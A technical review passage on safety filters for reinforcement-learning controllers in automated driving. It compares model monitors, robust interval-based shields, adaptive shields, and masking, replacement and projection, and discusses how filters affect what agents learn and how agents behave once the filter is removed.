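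A threshold of 0.9999 would have prevented this, because only hard braking passes it. But if the model's probability of a failure to yield were one in 20,000, accelerating would pass even that threshold, however often real drivers failed to yield. If the model's probability were 5% and the true one were 1%, the filter would unnecessarily forbid accelerating and keeping a constant speed, which would waste time.

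### Checking whether the world still fits the model

One response is to look for signs of the error while the car is driving. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, start from a controller they have proved safe for a particular model. They write the model in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. The proof shows that the car can't collide as long as it moves according to the model's equations, however many times the controller acts. The controller only specifies when each action is permitted, so the agent can still learn which permitted action to choose.

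A software tool turns the proven model into two tests that need only simple arithmetic. The controller monitor filters actions by checking whether they are permitted in the current state. The model monitor checks whether what happened in the last step is consistent with the model's equations. The agent must choose a permitted action if this second test passes, but may choose any action if it fails.

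Fulton and Platzer remove the filter when the model turns out to be wrong. They reason that the proof no longer applies, so there is no reason to confine the agent to the actions the proof permits. They prove that the agent stays safe as long as the model is accurate, but they do not guarantee safety once the agent departs from the permitted actions.

Their driving example is a cruise control that follows another car. The state consists of the distance d between the cars and the speed v at which it changes, which is negative when the cars are getting closer. Every T seconds, the follower can widen the gap with a relative acceleration A, narrow it with a relative acceleration B, or hold it if v is zero. Widening is always permitted. Narrowing is permitted only if

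d + vT − ½BT² ≥ (v − BT)² / 2A

The left side is the distance that remains after the follower narrows the gap for T seconds, and the right side is the distance it then needs in order to stop closing in. If A is 4 m/s², B is 2 m/s², T is half a second and the follower is closing in at 2 m/s, it may narrow the gap further when the gap is 3 metres, but not when it is 2 metres. In the model, only the follower determines the relative acceleration, which in effect assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes, the gap shrinks faster than the equations allow, and the model monitor detects this at the next step.

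Fulton and Platzer trained agents with Q-learning and then tested each one from 12,848 starting states. In the disturbed simulation, the distance between the cars had a 5% chance of suddenly falling by 2 units. The table shows how many starting states led to each result after 100,000 training steps.

| Agent and simulation | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
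| Unfiltered, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Filtered, disturbed | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Unfiltered, disturbed | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The filter prevented almost all crashes even when the simulation sometimes violated the model. But the filtered agent lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that filtering made this less common, but their figures contradict that. The unfiltered agent still crashed from 82% of the starting states after training, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter would help a competent driver.

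They also tried rewarding the agent for returning to states that fit the model. This reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34 when the chance of a disturbance was 50%, but made almost no difference when it was 5%.

This kind of monitor wouldn't detect the error in the left-turn example. The transition model there already includes drivers who fail to yield, so each failure fits it. Only the frequency is wrong, and detecting that requires statistics over many encounters. If the true rate were 1%, four or more failures in 100 encounters would happen less than 2% of the time. If it were 5%, they would happen about 74% of the time, so 100 encounters would usually be enough to raise suspicion, but by then about five drivers would have failed to yield.

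### Using the worst probability in an interval

A filter can instead allow for the error in advance. Suppose the model's 1% came from 100 observed encounters, in one of which the driver failed to yield. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, then runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. A robust filter uses the upper limit, 5.4%. The goal-reaching probability is then 0.946 for accelerating, 0.973 for constant speed and 0.989 for moderate braking. With λ = 0.98, the filter allows only the two braking actions, just as it would with the true figure.

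An interval MDP is an MDP with an interval for each transition probability. When an action has several possible next states, the filter finds the worst combination of probabilities that adds up to 1. It first gives every next state its lowest probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous state until that state reaches its upper limit, then to the second most dangerous, and so on.

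Suppose an action can lead to a collision with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05, to a tight gap with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, or to a clear road with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. From the tight gap, the car reaches its goal with probability 0.9. The worst combination is 0.05, 0.3 and 0.65, so the goal-reaching probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.65 = 0.92. Value iteration repeats this calculation for every state and action:

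P(s, a) ← min Σ p(s′) max P(s′, a′)

The minimum is over all probability distributions p that fit the intervals.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build such a filter from a fixed set of recorded data. They prove that, with a chosen confidence, every action the filter allows also meets the threshold under the true probabilities. As with other filters that check one action at a time, this doesn't limit the risk of a whole drive. Each interval extends from the estimated probability by

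η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

in both directions. N is the number of times the data contain that action in that state, and δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. With 100 encounters and δ = 0.05, η is 13.6 percentage points. The worst case is then 14.6%, and even moderate braking fails the test.

If the true rate is 1%, the filter allows accelerating only once η is below 1 percentage point, which takes about 18,400 encounters. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, about 800 would be enough. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals exist and say they chose their formula for its simplicity. If the whole model has to be correct with 95% confidence, all its transitions must share the 5% chance of error. With 100,000 transitions, their formula would require about 76,000 encounters instead of 18,400.

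The benchmarks were randomly generated MDPs, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and Pac-Man. Filtering helped most when data were scarce. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of runs with the filter scored better than the average run without it, whatever the amount of data.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) combines probability intervals with a risk allowance for the whole run. Every policy that the filter permits keeps the total risk within the limit, as long as the true probabilities lie in the intervals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove, under some further conditions, that for every policy that is safe under all probabilities in the intervals, the filter permits one that earns almost as much reward.

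The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 simulator samples of each action in each state. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no filter could meet the safety limit. With many samples, the agent earned nearly as much reward as one whose filter used the true probabilities. Agents whose filter used single estimates instead of intervals often earned good rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when samples were limited. Safety was measured over only 15 runs each time, so the evidence for the robust filter comes mainly from the proof.

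Driving would require an enormous amount of data. Sampling each of four actions 20,000 times in each of the 161,772 two-vehicle states on Bouton and colleagues' grid would take almost 13 billion samples. An engineer could pool similar situations, for example by assuming that drivers yield equally often at all speeds, but if that assumption is false, the model is wrong again. Samples are easier to collect in a simulator, but the resulting intervals describe simulated drivers rather than real ones.

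Intervals also don't help with events that are missing from the model. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designer already knows which transitions are possible. If the model has no transition for a driver who reverses out of the junction, that event has a probability of zero, however wide the other intervals are. The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can also learn which transitions exist, but only by assuming a minimum probability for each. If that minimum is 0.001, an event with that probability has a 5% chance of never appearing in 3,000 observations. Fulton and Platzer's model monitor could detect a reversing driver, but only after it has happened.

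Even a correct interval can become outdated, for example when ice makes it harder to stop. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) is about filtered controllers for systems that change.

### Learning the probabilities during training

A third response is to improve the model while the agent learns. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) assumes that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. The program counts how often each transition happens. After every 1,000 training runs, it uses these counts to compute new intervals for the probabilities, and then computes a new filter from the intervals.

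The pessimistic variant, called robust, uses the worst probabilities in the intervals, and the optimistic variant uses the best. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the pessimistic filter blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it. Before there are any data, the pessimistic filter therefore classifies nearly every action as unsafe, and the optimistic one classifies nearly every action as safe.

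The experiments used five small environments. The standard version of the filter is pessimistic and allows actions with a risk of up to 5% over the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. The table shows how often the final policy led to an unsafe run, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Environment | Danger | States | Unsafe runs |
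|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Another aircraft that changes altitude at random | 1,665 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | A predator that the agent may slip towards | 400 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Holes that the agent may slip into | 400 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | A risk of slipping at every step on one of two roads | 202 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | A gravity well that may pull the agent in | 2,000 | 3.9% |

Without a filter, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of runs at the crossroads and 99.2% in the gravity environment, although the agent received penalties for unsafe behaviour. In the gravity environment, a filter with the true probabilities was about as safe as the adaptive one, but its agent earned more than twice the reward because the adaptive filter did not have those probabilities.

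Of the five environments, the aircraft one is the most like traffic, because it is the only one where the danger moves by itself. It also had the highest share of unsafe runs, and the model improved most slowly there. Much of the risk was probably unavoidable, since a filter that used the true probabilities was only slightly safer.

The pessimistic variant didn't always produce the safer policy. In the aircraft environment, the agent first found an imperfect route. Because it used this route often, the intervals there became narrow, and the route looked safer than routes with little data. The filter then kept the agent on it even though a safer one may have existed. The optimistic variant let the agent try other routes until experience showed that they were dangerous.

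The results also depended strongly on how far ahead the filter looked. When it looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent at the crossroads chose the risky road and 40.1% of runs were unsafe. At 100 steps, the agent chose the safe road. More frequent updates to the filter raised the share of unsafe runs in the antlion environment, from 3.7% with an update every 1,500 runs to 9.7% with an update every 250.

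None of these environments contains road traffic, and "crossroads" is only a choice between two routes. The two papers on robust filters also used only benchmark problems, such as grid worlds, Pac-Man and a media-streaming buffer. Of the methods described here for handling a wrong model, only Fulton and Platzer's have been tested on driving, and only in simple simulations.

### Learning about danger without causing it

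A cautious filter can block the actions that would show it is too cautious. If the true rate of drivers failing to yield is 1%, the 800 encounters needed to justify accelerating would include about eight such drivers. The ego vehicle would crash about eight times if it accelerated in every encounter, but if it always waited, it would collect no data on how drivers respond when it accelerates.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues deal with errors in the model by letting the agent ignore the filter when it explores. In 5% of steps, it picks at random from all actions, including those the filter forbids. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped finding better routes in two of the five environments. Exploring without the filter may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road, because at a 5% rate an agent making a 28-step left turn would have a 76% chance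 of at least one unfiltered choice.

The ego vehicle can also learn from dangers other cars have met. It could watch them turn left or learn from recorded traffic. This avoids additional crashes, but, as with motion prediction, drivers may treat the ego vehicle differently from the recorded cars.

Some of the facts that determine which actions are safe can themselves be measured safely. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent several candidate models and allow only actions that are safe under all of them. The method discards a model when an observation contradicts it, and one version gives priority to actions that help distinguish the models. For example, if a car's maximum braking deceleration might be either 4 or 8 m/s², the car could keep the distance required for 4 m/s² and test its brakes on an empty road.

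In their cruise-control experiment, an unknown factor multiplied the relative acceleration. The agent had no crashes in 1,000 training runs, compared with 204 with their 2018 method. They also demonstrated the approach at a junction with another car and at a crosswalk, where a pedestrian may either stay on the pavement or step into the road. The proof holds only if one of the candidate models is correct, and there isn't always a safe experiment to choose between them. While the pedestrian is still walking along the pavement, both models fit, so the car has to be ready to stop.

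*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of candidates with limits on unknown quantities. In one case, a train has to stop before a certain point on a track of unknown slope. At first, the filter makes the train brake early enough for the steepest descent the designer considers possible. As the train measures its acceleration, the filter narrows the range of possible slopes and lets the train brake later. The designer also has to assume a limit on how quickly the slope can change, so that the filter can use measurements at one place to estimate the slope just ahead.

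Each update based on noisy measurements uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, which was one in ten million per run in most tests. A measurement can count towards only one round of updates. The agent has no access to the measured values, because it could otherwise pick the measurements that make risky actions look safe.

No filtered agent crashed in any of Feng and colleagues' four case studies, which involved trains, a robot and aircraft. In the aircraft study, the other pilot either follows the rules for avoiding collisions or may do anything, and the agent has to work out which before the two aircraft meet. The unfiltered agent crashed an average of 987 times during training. The adaptive filter prevented these crashes, and the agent's final score was 6.6, almost the same as the unfiltered agent's 6.7. The agent scored only 4.5 with a filter that couldn't learn.

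A filter for left turns could check whether an oncoming driver is slowing down before letting the ego vehicle turn. But the driver may speed up again, and the filter can learn how often this happens only from encounters in which a car has already begun to turn.

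## How does filtering change what the agent learns?

An agent that trains with a filter avoids the crashes that forbidden actions could cause, but it never finds out what those actions lead to. Unless the learning algorithm accounts for the filter, guesses about untried actions can distort the values the agent learns for the actions it does take.

### Counting only permitted actions

In Q-learning, the value of an action depends on the best value available in the next state. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps its speed and arrives close to a crosswalk that a pedestrian is about to enter. There the filter permits only braking, and the agent has these estimates:

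| Action near the crosswalk | Permitted | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | No | 0.90 |
| Constant speed | No | 0.70 |
| Moderate braking | Yes | 0.50 |
| Hard braking | Yes | 0.20 |

The agent has never accelerated in this state, so the 0.90 is a guess. A neural network might produce it because accelerating led to high rewards on a similar-looking road without a pedestrian. If each step gives a reward of −0.01 and γ is 0.9, the target value for keeping speed on the approach should be −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.44. The ordinary update takes the maximum over all four actions, so it uses the 0.90 and gets −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.80.

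If braking early is worth 0.58, an agent with the correct target brakes early. With the wrong target, it drives up to the crosswalk at constant speed and brakes only when the filter forces it to. An unfiltered agent would eventually accelerate there, collide and lower its estimate. The filtered agent can't accelerate there, so the error persists and spreads to earlier states, shrinking by only a tenth with each step.

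The remedy is to take the maximum over only the next state's safe actions, as Krasowski and colleagues do in their update for masked agents. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) uses the same update for a simulated hypersonic vehicle. To keep the controls smooth, its agent must also choose a permitted action close to its previous command, if there is one. The update still takes the maximum over all permitted actions, including those the agent can't choose because of this smoothness rule, so some values are probably too high.

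### Masking a policy network

PPO has no table of action values to restrict, since it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. A mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ φ(s, a′) π(a′ | s)

Suppose the network gives four actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the filter permits only the last two, which are braking actions. Their probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) cites work on strategy games by Huang and Ontañón showing that PPO can still compute a valid gradient from these probabilities. According to *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024), the same work found that masking invalid actions made training more efficient than penalising them, and scaled better with the number of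 actions.

The formula also explains why a masked agent may drive badly without its mask. Policy networks usually compute a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities. The scores of forbidden actions cancel out of π_m, so training near the crosswalk never lowers the score for accelerating there. That score can change only as a side effect of what the network learns in other states.

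Han and colleagues' own method learns the mask as well, for instance from pictures of Sudoku puzzles, using feedback on whether a rule has been broken. This greatly reduced violations, but the agent has to commit some to learn the mask, which is acceptable in Sudoku but not in traffic.

### Recording the proposed or the executed action

With replacement, the vehicle may execute a different action from the one the agent proposed, so the designer must decide which action the agent learns from. Suppose the agent proposes accelerating near the crosswalk and the filter brakes hard instead. The step gives a reward of −0.01 and leads to a state with value 0.30, so the target value is −0.01 + 0.27 = 0.26. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording this step, shown here with a penalty of 0.1 for being corrected.

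| Recorded action | Accelerating moves towards | Hard braking moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 0.26 | no change |
| Proposed, with penalty | 0.16 | no change |
| Executed | no change | 0.26 |
| Both, with penalty for the proposed one | 0.16 | 0.26 |

If the agent records the executed action, it learns the correct value for hard braking, but its estimate for accelerating stays at 0.90. The agent therefore keeps proposing to accelerate, and the filter brakes hard every time, although moderate braking would be better. *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) nevertheless describes a lane-changing agent that learns from safe actions. Its filter predicts whether human drivers are about to change lanes and can substitute a default action, such as staying in lane.

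If the agent learns from the proposed action, the estimate for accelerating falls to 0.26. That is accurate as long as the filter is present, because proposing to accelerate leads to hard braking. But without the penalty, the agent has no reason to prefer braking by itself over letting the filter do it.

Recording executed actions causes a further problem for PPO, which assumes that its data come from its current policy. If the network gives hard braking a probability of 1%, a record full of hard braking violates this assumption.

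### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a simulated four-rotor drone steady. They used five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each configuration. The filtered agents never violated the safety limits, while the unfiltered ones still violated them after their learning had levelled off.

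On the quadrotor task, replacing a rejected action with a random safe one earned more reward on average than masking or projection. Projection moves a rejected action only as far as the edge of the safe action set. After several such corrections in a row, the quadrotor was often in a state with few safe actions left. Small rounding errors could also leave the projection's optimization problem without a solution.

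Penalising the agent for being corrected led to the highest rewards and the fewest interventions, with both replacement and projection. The penalised agents even did better on average than the unfiltered ones. Learning from the executed action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement, most clearly for PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement changes the agent's action more than projection does.

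These results are weak evidence about masking in a car. Krasowski and colleagues report that masking performed well with a short list of actions. For continuous actions, their mask could only permit a range with the same centre as the full range. Suppose a car can choose any acceleration from −8 to +2 m/s², and only values up to −2 are safe. The full range is centred on −3, so the mask could permit only −4 to −2, which would rule out emergency braking. Krasowski and colleagues also mention a study of adaptive cruise control by Brosowsky and colleagues, in which masking led to slightly faster learning than projection.

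### Masks for continuous steering and acceleration

Stolz and colleagues developed masks for more general sets of permitted actions. One of them, the ray mask, moves each action along a straight line towards the centre c of the permitted set:

a′ = c + (d_permitted / d_full) × (a − c)

d_permitted and d_full are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edges of the permitted set and the full set. If accelerations from −8 to −2 m/s² are permitted, c is −5. For an action above −5, the two distances are 3 and 7. A choice of 0 becomes −5 + 3/7 × 5 ≈ −2.9 m/s², and a choice of +2 becomes −2.

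The ray mask also changes actions that are already safe. For example, it can change a choice of −3 m/s² to −4.1 m/s², so the same network output can produce gentle braking in one state and firm braking in another. The agent has to learn these differences, but the learning algorithm needs no change because, as Stolz and colleagues prove, the ray mask leaves PPO's gradient formula the same.

A mask for cars should handle steering and braking together, since both use the tyres' grip. The combinations within a fixed limit on total acceleration form a circle, and the largest rectangle inside a circle covers only 64% of it. The masks of Stolz and colleagues can use polygons that fit more closely, but the permitted set must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a car can avoid an obstacle by swerving left or right but not by driving straight on,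 the set of safe steering angles has a gap in the middle and isn't convex.

Stolz and colleagues compared three masks with a method that replaces a disallowed action with a random permitted one. The generator mask builds each action from a fixed number of directions, and the distributional mask removes the part of the probability distribution outside the permitted set. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs for a robot that steers around an obstacle, two quadrotors, and a walking robot with a power limit.

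| Method | Obstacle | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | – |

On the quadrotors, masking and replacement were about equally good, so the advantage of replacement in the earlier benchmark may have been due to the crude mask used there. Masking was clearly better on the other two tasks. The unfiltered walking robot scored low partly because a run ended as soon as the robot exceeded the power limit, which more than 92% of all possible actions do. The distributional mask was too slow for this task, taking about 170 times as much computing time as unfiltered training. The ray mask took 2.7 times as much as unfiltered training, the generator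 mask 1.6 times and replacement 2.5 times.

None of these tasks involved driving. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* tested masks in the CARLA driving simulator to prevent jerky steering rather than collisions. The agent chose among 11 steering positions and two throttle settings, and the mask permitted only steering positions close to the current one, which left at most 10 of the 22 actions. A related version let the agent choose a change in steering instead of a position. This version reached a set level of reward after about a million training steps, roughly twice as fast as an agent with all 22 actions.

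The agents that learned faster didn't always drive better. On routes with one turn, the agent with all the actions did best. The agent that chose changes in steering reached its goal in 70% of 20 test runs, and the masked agent in 25%. On straight roads, both restricted agents always reached the goal.

### Easier learning and lost opportunities

A filter that prevents collisions can also simplify the task. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) points out that an agent that explores at random often drives into something and gets stuck. The paper's driving agent has a mask that clips its planned path so that it doesn't hit stationary obstacles. The agent still has to learn how to deal with moving road users, but collisions with parked cars no longer interrupt its training.

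The reward can be simpler too, because it no longer has to teach the agent to avoid crashes. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, found that filtering helped an agent on motorways, much as it had helped Bouton and colleagues' agent in a left turn past a pedestrian. Wang's agent controls steering and acceleration directly, and its filter works by projection.

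The filter uses a quantity h, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead minus the distance the ego vehicle needs to stay safe. Under normal conditions, h may shrink by at most 3h per second. This allows a rate of up to 30 m/s when h is 10 metres, but only 3 m/s when h is 1 metre. The filter therefore intervenes more strongly as the car gets closer to the limit.

Wang trained PPO agents on 40-second scenes from recorded German motorway traffic. The filtered agent reached its goal in 93.2% of the test scenes and the unfiltered agent in 83.4%. But in interactive traffic in the SUMO simulator, the filter reduced the share of goals reached from 88.0% to 68.8%.

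An overcautious filter can keep an agent from reaching some goals, as at the junctions in Aachen, but that explains only part of the loss in SUMO. Another agent in SUMO had the same filter but was penalized for being corrected, and it reached 82.4% of its goals. Most of the loss was therefore due to what the unpenalized agent had learned rather than to a lack of permitted actions.

### What happens when the filter is removed

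Wang also tested the trained agents without their filter. Each table cell gives the share of motorway test scenes with a collision, the share in which the car left the road, and the share in which it reached its goal. The last row shows results for the masked lane-changing agent from the 2020 study of set-based prediction.

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 3.1%, 0.7%, 83.4% |
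| Filter | 0%, 0%, 93.2% | 29.3%, 18.9%, 47.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 0%, 0%, 88.1% | 4.3%, 0.3%, 90.0% |
| Mask (lane changes) | 0%, 0%, 85.7% | 23%, 0%, 60.7% |

When tested without the filter, the agent trained with it collided almost ten times as often as the agent trained without it. In SUMO, it left the road in 34% of scenes. Wang's explanation is that such an agent has never been in a risky situation. But the penalised agent had never been in one either, and it was about as safe as the agent trained without the filter. Those two differed by only about 11 collisions in roughly 900 scenes, which could be due to chance.

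A more likely cause is that the first agent had learned to rely on the filter to brake and steer. It lost no points for proposing a dangerous action, because the filter corrected the action and the agent received the reward for the corrected one. With the penalty, an agent lost points in proportion to the size of the correction. A correction of half the maximum acceleration took away 25 points, compared with 1,000 for a collision. Wang tested only the best agent from each type of training, so it's unclear how much the results vary between training runs.

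Dependence on the filter matters even if nobody plans to remove the filter. If a software fault disabled it in one scene in 1,000, then at the collision rates in the table, the agent trained without the penalty would collide in about 0.03% of all scenes and the penalised agent in about 0.004%. An agent that relies on the filter also spends more time near the limit of what the filter allows, where errors in the filter's model are most dangerous.

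Masked agents need a different remedy because they never propose forbidden actions and so cannot be penalised for them. Rastgoftar reports that Hou and colleagues developed masked training methods that also teach the agent to avoid invalid actions, so that it still performs well when the mask is removed. They tested these methods in strategy games.

### Filtering in training, in use, or both

A filter that is active only in training prevents crashes while the agent explores, but Wang's results show how badly the agent may drive once the filter is removed. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) proposes reducing the protection gradually when training an agent to change lanes. A teacher agent, trained earlier in a different motorway simulation, intervenes when the student is about to do something unsafe, and intervenes less as the student improves.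 Because the teacher also learned by trial and error, its corrections aren't guaranteed to be safe, unlike those of a verified filter.

Adding the filter only after training makes sense if the agent trains in a simulator, where crashes are harmless. The agent then encounters dangerous situations as it learns, and training takes less computation because the filter doesn't run at every step. Agents filtered only during testing did well in both the 2020 lane-changing study and the platoon experiments.

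However, an agent trained without the filter estimates values as if it could take actions that the filter will forbid, which is the error in the crosswalk example. It can also get stuck. If it proposes to go and the filter makes it wait, it may be in the same state at the next step and propose to go again. An agent trained with the filter can learn from such repetitions that another action would get it moving.

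A filter added after training also protects only against the faults it checks for. *Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Overtaking Maneuvers* (2024) describes a racing agent whose safety layer deals with trajectories that the car can't physically follow. The agent trained with exact data on its opponent's speed. In testing, errors in that data with a standard deviation of 0.7 m/s led it to propose such trajectories. The layer can't check for collisions in the same way, because it would need to predict the opponent's motion, and the system was designed to work without such predictions.
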